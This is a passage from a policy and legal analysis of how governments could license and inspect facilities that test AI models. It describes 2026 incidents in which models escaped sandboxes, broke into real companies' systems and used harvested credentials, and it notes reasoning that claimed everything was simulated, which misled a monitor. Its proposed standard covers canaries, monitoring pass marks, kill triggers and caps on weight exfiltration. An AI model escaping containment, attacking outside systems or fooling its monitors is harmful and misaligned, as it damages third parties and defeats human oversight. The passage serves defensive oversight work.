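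Stein and colleagues use this pattern to recommend a division of work for AI. Public bodies should take part directly in evaluating models for critical risks, such as those to national security, especially where testers need access to a model's internal workings. A private market, under public oversight, could handle evaluations that use only a model's inputs and outputs, as well as audits of how a company manages risk and protects its systems from intruders. Public and private auditors can also share a single audit, because the paper separates developing an audit, collecting the evidence and judging it.

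Checking a test facility seems similar to a security audit, which they leave to private firms unless it involves information that could harm the public if it leaked. A facility that holds unreleased models with their filters off, along with details of unpublished flaws in common products, fits that exception. By their criteria, a public body should be directly involved in at least the most sensitive inspections.

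The evidence behind the recommendation is limited, because the study describes who does audits in each industry but doesn't measure whether those audits work. It also scores each industry from 1 to 3 based on its risks, the difficulty of auditing it and its market. Accounting gets 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while advanced AI could fall anywhere between 1.7 and 2.86. That range is too wide to show how closely AI oversight should resemble nuclear oversight. The answer depends on a separate judgement about how dangerous the models are.

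Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of public auditing staff if the risks remain high and a few companies continue to dominate the market. They counted auditing staff in other industries and scaled the numbers by revenue to match a US AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Aviation's 1,800 staff become 600 to 900, and the 1,200 for medical devices become 100 to 200. Nuclear cybersecurity has only about 40, but because its market is small, the scaled figure is 1,250 to 2,000. They call the estimates rough and acknowledge that the need for audits may not grow in proportion to revenue.

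Their estimates for individual audits are more useful for planning. If the risks prove high, an expert attack on one model could, within a few years, take 10 to 100 people working for a month. A cybersecurity audit would take two to five people to run the tests, one to three to judge the results and up to one to manage the project, each for a month. At that rate, inspecting 20 facilities twice a year would require roughly 12 to 30 full-time staff. This excludes lawyers, incident investigators and the extra difficulty of inspecting a place where models are meant to carry out attacks. Even so, supervising facilities looks much cheaper than having government test every model itself.

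Leicht would give more of the work to private evaluators, even inside AI companies. He argues that the US government lacks the necessary expertise, that company staff would be less open with officials, and that putting government employees inside private companies is too intrusive. His point about expertise is a strong reason to hire private experts to gather evidence but a weaker reason to let them make the final decision, and Leicht himself leaves further action to the government. He accepts that evaluators who know the companies well may become too friendly with them. Stein and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which a public body, not the audited company, chooses the private auditor.

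### Limits on inspection in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with the owner of an electrical and plumbing firm who had turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. Routine inspections are still possible because an inspector can get a warrant without evidence of a violation by showing that the business was chosen under a neutral plan. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the owner, so inspectors can still arrive unannounced.

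The Court allows searches of closely regulated businesses without a warrant if they serve a substantial public interest and are necessary to the regulation. The law must also give owners notice to expect inspections and limit their time, place and scope. *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld such a search at a Brooklyn junkyard, where police found stolen vehicles. But in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which concerned police access to hotel guest registers, the Court noted that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It held that hotels must have a chance to contest a demand for records before a neutral decision-maker. Officers who suspect tampering in the meantime can guard the register.

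AI test facilities have no long history of regulation, which counts against adding them to the list of industries that can be inspected without a warrant. But the Court observed in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, that a long history could not be the only test, because new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power would then always be exempt from such inspections. Since a court might not accept that argument for AI, a cautious legislature would provide for warrants under a published inspection plan, a quick hearing on demands for records, and immediate action in an emergency.

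Owners can also object that a right of entry takes their property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that gave union organisers access to farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking even though the access was intermittent. However, it said that health and safety inspections required as a condition of a licence or permit would generally not be takings if the access is related and proportionate to the risk. Its examples included inspections of nuclear material. Regular visits to check a sandbox would probably meet this test, but a permanent government office on the premises would be harder to defend.

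Trade secrets raise a similar problem. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a chemical company had given the government secret test data to get its pesticides approved. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that disclosing them could be a taking if the law promised confidentiality when the company submitted the data. If the law had instead warned that officials might use or disclose the data, the company had accepted those terms in return for approval. A supervisor should therefore tell operators before they apply which records it may copy, share or publish. The Court limited this reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. An operator could similarly argue that running software on its own computers is an ordinary use of property.

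Giving powers to private bodies raises a separate legal problem. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set terms for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court accepted a system in which producers proposed prices and a public commission decided. It applied the same reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a private company helped to administer a telecommunications fund under a federal agency. Private enforcement is more contentious. Federal appeals courts disagreed in 2023 and 2024 about a private horse-racing authority that could investigate and punish people, and the Supreme Court sent the cases back for reconsideration in 2025. The safest course is for a private inspector to collect evidence and recommend a stop order that a public official issues.

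The Fourth Amendment can still apply when the government uses private inspectors. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests by private railway companies because federal rules had required or encouraged the tests. Leicht's evaluators would put some distance between officials and the companies, but the amendment's limits would probably still apply if the government forced the companies to admit them.

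### The European counterpart

Businesses in Europe have comparable protection under the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the United Kingdom. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation after French competition inspectors searched company offices and seized documents without a judge's approval. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), the court indicated that effective review by a judge afterwards could make up for the lack of a prior warrant, though the Czech company had not had such a review. The Convention also protects property but lets states control its use in the public interest if they strike a fair balance. A licence that sets out clear powers and allows a prompt appeal fits this approach well.

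EU law also limits what private regulators can do. In *Meroni* (1958), the European Court of Justice allowed a public authority to delegate clearly defined executive powers to outside bodies under its supervision, but not broad discretion over policy. A private inspector could check a facility against a detailed standard, but letting the inspector decide how much risk the public should accept would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

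### A model kept as evidence

Suppose an evaluator is testing an unreleased model on its own servers when the model breaks into a real company's computer systems. The test contract requires the evaluator to return or delete the weights within a week. The supervisor orders the evaluator to preserve the weights and not return them.

The supervisor has good reason to want the facility's copy of a model kept for investigators. Anthropic changed its explanation of the 2026 incidents after rerunning the models involved, which required the right version of each. If the developer has an identical copy, it could keep that one instead, and a digital fingerprint could show that the two match. But investigators may not want to depend on a company whose conduct they are examining.

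Under the order, the developer loses control over one copy of its most valuable secret and faces a greater risk of theft, although it can still use its own copy. The evaluator must keep a server out of use and break a promise to its client. If the preserved system contains another firm's simulated network, that firm's test answers remain there too. The victim has an interest in keeping evidence that might support a claim for damages.

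The developer has arguments under American law but might not win. Courts have not settled when keeping a digital copy becomes an unreasonable seizure. In *United States v. Ganias*, investigators copied an accountant's hard drives and kept the copies for more than two years. A federal appeals panel ruled against the government in 2014, but the full court reversed the result in 2016 without deciding that question. A claim for compensation looks weaker. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), the government held a distributor's drugs as evidence in a case against someone else until the drugs expired, and a federal appeals court awarded the distributor nothing. The developer here would lose less, since it still has the model. Its case would be much stronger if the government used the weights for its own research or let them leak.

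A licence condition could have settled most of this before the test. It could require the evaluator to seal an encrypted copy of the model after a serious incident and store it on the premises, with the developer and the supervisor each holding part of the key. It could limit storage to 30 days unless the supervisor justified an extension to a judge. It could also specify who pays for storage and who may run the model, and require proof of deletion at the end.

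Because the developer does not hold the licence, the condition must also require the evaluator to put the same terms in every client contract. The developer would know the rules before it handed over the weights, as Monsanto did under the later pesticide law, and could not accuse the evaluator of breaking its promise. If the developer kept the weights on its own servers and gave the evaluator remote access, the evaluator would have no copy to preserve, and the supervisor would need a power over the developer itself.

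## What present law lets a supervisor reach

As of late November 2026, none of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires a licence to run a test facility. These laws put duties on developers or their auditors. An authority that wants to change how a facility works has to go through one of those groups, rely on the operator's agreement, or sue after something has gone wrong, as California did in November.

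### Duties on developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) applies to companies that train the most advanced models. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly the danger of at least 50 deaths, an attack with chemical or biological weapons, or theft or damage above $1 billion, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company. Developers also regularly send the state summaries of how they assess those internal dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

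California law gives the state some view of a developer's own facility, but the developer largely sets the terms because it writes the framework it must follow. A developer that promises to test only in a sealed environment with constant monitoring could break the law by failing to do so, but the state would find a violation much harder to prove if the developer had promised only "appropriate" precautions.

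SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and none of the 2026 escapes is known to have done so. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in at another company. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked experts to consider adding incidents like the Hugging Face attack to the definition, as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports.

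New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also requires annual independent audits from 2028. Those audits could bring an outsider into a developer's test environment every year, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act guarantees.

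An evaluator such as Irregular falls outside all three laws because it tests models that other companies train. A state could ask Anthropic what happened at Irregular, but until late July Anthropic didn't know the network was open. An Illinois auditor might find such a fault by checking every place a developer's models run. The evaluator could still refuse to let the auditor in, unless its contract with the developer required it to cooperate.

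### European powers over models

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers, which it has been able to use since August 2026 against providers of general-purpose models, meaning companies that put broadly capable models on the EU market. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and any further information it needs to judge whether a provider is complying. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that could affect the whole Union, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

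The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing information or access. For a large developer, that maximum is far higher than a $1 million penalty in California.

These powers are still poorly suited to a test facility. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions entry to premises, and both apply to the model's provider. The Commission could demand the logs Anthropic kept from its tests at Irregular, but not Irregular's network settings or the logs of its other clients.

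A bigger obstacle is that the act generally excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, which is when much of the riskiest testing happens. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI described as an "even more capable pre-release model". Providers of the most capable models must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack, and in practice that work has to start before release. But that duty is mostly about preventing theft, and only an ambitious reading would make it require providers to contain an unreleased model.

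The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, covers more of a model's life. Signatories agree to manage serious risks during development as well as after release, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators alongside their own tests, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search early and find nobody qualified. Under the code, outside evaluators should have appropriate information security, but developers choose them. A developer that follows the code may therefore send more of its models to outside facilities that no authority has checked.

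### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 about the people who check AI companies. SB 813 creates the status of "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Governor Newsom's executive order moves that deadline to 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

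The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of six kinds of failing, including conflicts of interest, false statements in an application and "lapses in cybersecurity". Such lapses could include those in an evaluator's own test network. If Irregular had held a designation when its network was open to the internet, the agency would have had a good reason to suspend the designation.

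Suspension would not have closed the facility, however, because an evaluator that lost its designation could keep testing for any client that still trusted it. SB 813 states that nobody has to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit to develop or operate a model in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the announcement from the office of the law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

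The agency might not learn of the lapse. It can ask for documents to verify an application, and each designated organisation must send it an annual report. But the report need only summarise the organisation's methods and describe changes to its funding, governance and application details. The organisation can also make any redactions needed to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. SB 813 gives no one the power to enter a facility or demand the logs of a run, and it requires no one to report an escape.

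The law may matter more in court. If someone claims an AI model caused harm, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A developer could use a good audit to show it took care, and a victim could use a bad one to show the developer ignored a warning. Ball's proposal is more generous to developers because it would protect audited companies from some lawsuits altogether.

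The second law, AB 1405, is compulsory. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. The enacted text defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs in order to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor who checks whether a developer is following its SB 53 framework would probably have to register. A firm that measures how well a model can hack probably would not, because it tests the model's skill rather than the developer's controls. The law may therefore not cover most of the work that makes a facility dangerous.

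AB 1405 would be more useful for regulating inspectors. A registered auditor must follow recognised industry standards where they exist and keep its evidence for at least ten years. Its report must list the limits of the audit, including any systems the auditor could not examine. The auditor may not audit a system it designed or operated for the client, so an evaluator that ran a test range for a developer could not then certify the range.

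The auditor gives its report to the client, though, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to send it to the state. If the agency receives a complaint that an auditor has broken the rules, it can obtain the information reasonably needed to investigate. It can remove the auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision, and refer the case to the attorney general. Complaints about licensed accountants go to California's accountancy board instead. An employee who knew that an audit had overlooked a leaking test network could file a complaint, and the law forbids the auditor to retaliate. The state has no similar power to investigate the audited facility.

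Newsom's order tells the agency to finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029, because an executive order cannot change the date in the statute. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told CIO Dive that she sees the two laws as a first step towards a system that requires more audits.

### Federal testing by agreement

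The US government tests AI models mainly by agreement with their developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and has renegotiated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research. A developer that pulled out would upset the White House but break no law. The agreements also focus on what models can do. They would let CAISI's experts examine a model closely but give them no authority over the private facilities that test it.

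The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 deals more directly with control. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An external auditor could examine a developer's test environment if the company included that in the auditor's remit. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Neither Irregular nor any other evaluator signed it.

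In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposes that Congress make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before the most capable models reach the public. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If CAISI missed the evaluation deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. A heavy workload at CAISI could therefore weaken the requirement. Khan suggests a time-limited extension as a better default.

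OpenAI would withhold a veto so that developers remain responsible for their own decisions. Khan accepts that there is a legitimate case against putting a single government censor between a company and its customers, but objects that publishing a warning or suing afterwards cannot undo a catastrophe. A few days later, Anthropic instead proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

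Both proposals are weak on test facilities because they control the release of models, and the escapes of 2026 happened during tests. Compulsory evaluation would also create more dangerous testing, and a strict deadline would give evaluators another reason to hurry. OpenAI's plan for incident reports covers only models already in use, except when weights are stolen, so it would not have applied to most of what happened at Irregular.

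A more promising part of the blueprint would require developers of the most capable models to undergo regular technical assessments by organisations that CAISI had certified. The assessments would cover models in use inside the company, security and internal monitoring, all of which affect how safely a developer runs its own facility. Khan doubts that a private network of assessors is the obvious choice when there are only about five leading developers, because government staff could do the work sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. The government would need money and people for this, however. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects the salaries of scarce experts to be a tighter constraint than computing power.

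The blueprint would also override state laws that deal with the same risks. Khan warns that developers could spend years under neither system if Congress did this before CAISI had working methods and enough staff. A court might then treat a state's licence for test facilities as a rule about the "same" risks and strike it down, even though the federal law had no rules for facilities.

### California's suit against OpenAI

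An authority willing to go to court can already use general law directly against a facility. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack foreseeable because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". The state doesn't need an AI statute because it relies on a law against unfair competition and on the much older law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

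The unfair competition claim rests partly on the allegation that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure sandboxes under constant oversight, then failed to follow its own policies. This approach works well against a company that talks a lot about safety, but it would be harder to use against an evaluator that says little in public about its network. It could also encourage operators to say less. The state also alleges unauthorised access to other people's systems, which does not depend on what OpenAI promised.

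The nuisance claim depends on whether the testing is too dangerous to the public. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI could reply that testing a model's hacking ability before release has great social value, but that only weakly justifies testing it in a sandbox it can escape. The state will have more trouble showing what a reasonable operator would have done about a software flaw that nobody knew about. It tries to avoid this problem by alleging that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. If the evidence supports that, the case will depend more on OpenAI's monitoring than on the flaw.

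OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

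The case also shows how much information an authority can get without a right of inspection. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which had not been public. But the complaint describes the company's answers to subpoenas as little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident, while the state points to an agent that broke into an Australian government health portal in June. An inspector with access to the logs could have settled much of this without a lawsuit.

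Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could bring out a fuller account through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. A settlement could end the case before that happens. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, but its investigations can take years, and it generally has no jurisdiction over genuine non-profits, so some evaluators would fall outside its authority.

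The most valuable remedy California could win is an injunction, a court order that would require OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments. It would work much like licence conditions, and a judge could punish the company for ignoring it. But it would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would have to write technical rules for one facility based on whatever evidence the two sides presented.

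The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 for each violation. If the court treated each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $200,000 each, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for the many misleading communications it made in marketing pelvic mesh. The penalty an operator faces therefore depends heavily on how a judge counts violations and on how much the operator has advertised its safety.

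Criminal law is a less likely route because the main federal computer crime statute punishes people who intentionally gain access to a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors would have to prove that a person intended the attack on Hugging Face, even though a model initiated it. Irregular's staff did not know that their network was open, and no one at OpenAI is known to have meant the agents to attack.

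### The proposed power to stop a model

California may soon have stronger powers. "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", a report that the Government Operations Agency prepared with four outside experts, recommends that the state set compulsory safety standards and license organisations to test models against them. The plan resembles work on licensed private regulators by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, who was one of the four experts. The licensed organisations would get enough access to the models to assess them continually and would give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These requirements would fix one of SB 813's main weaknesses.

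The report also recommends letting officials halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and withdraw the order once the danger passed. The state's emergency services office would investigate afterwards.

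This power is fast enough for a stop order, but its threshold is too high for routine supervision. An inspector who found an open internet connection before a test would have evidence of a fault but not of an imminent catastrophe. It is also unclear who would have to obey. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, describes the power as one for cases where the developer cannot or will not contain its system. If an evaluator held a copy of the weights on its own servers, the developer might be unable to switch that copy off. A law meant to cover such cases would also have to name the facility's operator.

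Other recommendations would also help a supervisor. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Another recommendation is that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers instead of letting developers hire them.

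If the legislature adopted the plan, it would come closer than any existing law to licensing a facility. The state could make good containment a condition of an organisation's licence, and an organisation that had its licence revoked would then lose its official work. A developer's own test environment would still need no licence. An evaluator that did only private tests for developers would not need one either under the present outline.

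None of this is law yet. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Lawmakers return on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

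### The gaps

The table sets out what each instrument would give an authority that wanted to supervise a test facility.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Access for the authority | Compulsory? | Sanction | Gap for facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers | Published frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation | No right of entry; many escapes need no report |
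| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek designation | Application documents and annual reports | No | Suspension or loss of designation | Facilities can operate without designation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors that check compliance with state law | Registration details; information for investigating a complaint | Yes, from 2029 | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | Tests of a model's skills probably fall outside |
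| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Published safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, from 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Evaluators' facilities fall outside |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Annual independent audits | Yes, audits from 2028 | State enforcement against the developer | An evaluator can refuse the auditor entry |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Documents, and the model itself, including source code | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Most testing before release falls outside |
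| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Risk reports and notice of serious breaches | No | None of its own; the act still applies | The developer judges the evaluator's security |
| CAISI agreements | Developers that sign | Models, before and after release | No | None | No authority over private facilities |
| White House Accord | Six companies | None guaranteed; each company has an external auditor | No | None | No evaluator signed |
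| OpenAI's federal proposal | Developers of the most capable models | Models before release; regular assessments | Would be | No power to block a release | Incident reports would mostly exclude tests |
| California's general law | Any business it can sue, including an operator | Subpoenas and discovery | Yes | Injunction, loss of profits, $2,500 per violation | Usually acts after the harm |
| California's November proposal | Developers and licensed verification organisations | Unredacted findings from assessments | Would be | Emergency shutdown; loss of licence | No licence for the facility itself |

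## Writing a standard for a facility

A legislature that licensed test facilities would also need a standard, so that operators know what they have to do and inspectors know what to check. In late September 2026, NPR found that outside evaluators still had no uniform set of rules. The closest thing to one came on 16 October, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents while training or testing agents. The agencies aimed the practices particularly at unreleased models with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices are voluntary, so a supervisor who wanted to enforce them would have to turn each one into a check that an operator can pass or fail.

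### Equipment or results

A standard can specify the equipment operators must install or the results they must achieve. Equipment rules are easy to check, but they become outdated quickly, and an operator can follow them and still have a vulnerable network. OpenAI's sealed environment used a proxy, an intermediary server that fetched software packages so that the test machines didn't need their own internet connection. SC Media reports that the models escaped through an unknown flaw in that proxy. The environment would have met a rule requiring a proxy despite this flaw.

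Rules about results come closer to what the public cares about, which is that no model reaches a system outside its boundary, but it is hard to prove that a facility meets them. If models escaped in 1 of every 10,000 runs, the upper limit that Irregular gives for its own escape rate, a facility would have a 90% chance of seeing no escape in 1,000 runs. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 runs without an escape, and it would have to be sure of noticing every escape.

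Most clauses should therefore prescribe a test that the safeguard must pass. For example, the operator could choose any firewall that stops a test program inside the sandbox from reaching the internet. Equipment rules still make sense where the right answer is simple and unlikely to change, such as a rule that the operator keep logs on a machine the agent cannot reach.

### The boundary and the targets

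The authorised boundary should list the permitted systems by network address and forbid everything else. If the model has an outside connection, the boundary should also state what the model may use it for, which AISI's prompt left out. Written limits can't by themselves keep a model inside the boundary. Irregular's instructions gave the models the made-up company's name and internal addresses, but Irregular says the models still targeted the real domain in a handful of runs. The operator therefore has to load the same list into its network controls. An inspector can then compare the signed boundary, the exact prompt and the network rules, and any mismatch is a breach even if the run went well.

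The boundary should also include a permitted way for the model to stop its task. Before the January break-in at Irregular, Claude Opus 4.6 could not abort its task. A facility could show that this option works with a log of a trial run in which the model stops and the session closes.

Operators also have to make sure that fictional targets match nothing real. Using names that no outsider can own is safer than the rechecks Irregular plans. The bodies that manage internet names have reserved endings such as ".test" for testing and ".internal" for private networks. A model might take ".test" as a sign that it is in an exercise, so ".internal" is the better choice. If the scenario needs an ordinary web address, the operator can usually buy the domain for a few dollars a year. The evidence of compliance is a registration record or a dated search for every name in the test. These steps don't protect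 organisations with similar names, and one model at Irregular reached such an organisation's site and picked up credentials that someone had posted there.

### Checking isolation before each run

The operator should test what the network allows before each run, because the settings may not match the access it actually gives. A small program with the same permissions as the agent should try to reach a server that the operator controls on the public internet, using ordinary web traffic, domain name lookups, and any proxy that supplies software. If the network is supposed to be closed and any attempt succeeds, the run should not start.

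The operator should also open a harmless route from time to time to confirm that the program finds it. To show compliance, the operator needs an automatic, time-stamped result for each run and a record of each deliberate opening. The check takes seconds and needs no staff, so it would hardly slow even a busy operator.

Judging whether a type of test is safe enough takes longer, but the operator doesn't have to repeat it for every run. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary by lawyers, explains that under the October practices one risk assessment can cover several runs. Senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk before the runs begin. Under the practices, operators should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Operators should repeat the isolation check during a run that lasts for hours, because the agent may have changed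 something since the start.

### Credentials and weights

To limit the damage an agent can do, each agent should have its own credentials, which open only systems inside the boundary and expire when the run ends. An inspector can test the expiry by trying to log in with credentials from a finished run. Staff passwords should never be on a machine that the agent can reach. For the evaluators' own accounts, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, recommends hardware security keys and automatic expiry (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

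A facility that holds a copy of the weights needs stronger protection. Hurel and her co-authors suggest secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer that shield the weights from the rest of the machine) and systems that block file exports. The October practices warn that the agent itself might copy the weights or run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

A cap on the rate of outgoing data is a cheap extra barrier. The weights of advanced models are very large files, so the cap makes them slow to copy. At one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte model takes more than 11 days. The operator can show that the cap works by trying to send out a dummy file of the same size and recording when the alarm goes off.

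### Live monitoring and stopping

Under the October practices, operators should monitor the model, the host machine, the network and the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, objects that this list omits accounts and access tokens. The objection has some merit for test facilities, since Mythos 5 used a security company's credentials to get further into that company's systems.

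Ordinary alarms are of little use in a hacking test because the agent's legitimate work sets them off. The October practices suggest canaries, which are decoys such as a fake password file or an idle server. If the operator puts them just outside the authorised boundary, no legitimate task should touch them, so an alert is much more likely to mean an escape. But a canary only detects an agent that touches it, and an agent on the open internet could miss them all.

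The standard should set a pass mark for the monitoring as a whole. The operator can plant imitation escapes in test runs and count how many its monitors catch while the run is still going. Catching 20 out of 20 supports a true detection rate of at least 86%, with 95% confidence. The operator would have to catch 59 out of 59 to support a rate of at least 95%. These rates apply only to escapes like the ones the operator planted. Some of the imitations should include model reasoning with emphatic statements that everything is simulated, because such reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

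The operator should decide before the run which events will stop it automatically. These should include traffic to any address outside the boundary, contact with a canary and the loss of a monitor, since an agent that disabled its monitor could otherwise carry on unobserved. The October practices also call for operators to pause similar agents, which is sensible given that hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The operator can use a drill to measure how many seconds pass between the trigger and the halt. Any staff member on duty should also be able to stop a run without asking a manager, and the drill should include a junior employee doing so.

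### Staff

Hurel and her co-authors recommend security screening and training for evaluators' staff, and checklists for closing accounts when people leave. An inspector can compare the list of active accounts with current employees. Screening matters most where staff can access model weights or unpublished software flaws, which a dishonest employee could sell.

But honest mistakes contributed to the escapes of 2026, and dishonest employees played no known part in them. The standard should therefore also separate duties, so that the person who designs a test does not certify its isolation. Irregular has promised an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. A supervisor could ask for that team's findings and for proof that the firm acted on them. If the team hasn't found a fault in a year of complex tests, it probably isn't looking hard enough.

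### Configuration records and logs

A configuration record lets the operator answer questions about a run long after it ends. SC Media's commentary proposes that each record include the date, the version of the test environment, the list of targets, and the model and safeguard settings. The record should also show whether the run shared systems with other customers and where to find the retained evidence. It has to give the "effective" network policy, meaning the access the run actually had. At Irregular, a record of the intended policy would have been wrong. The isolation check shows the effective policy, so the system can copy the result into the record automatically.

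The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, covers some of the same points in its July 2026 guidance, *Best Practice*. The guidance recommends that evaluators label each version of a test, record the exact version of the code, and keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and of what happened in the environment. An inspector can check all this by choosing an old run at random and asking the operator to explain its set-up from the records alone.

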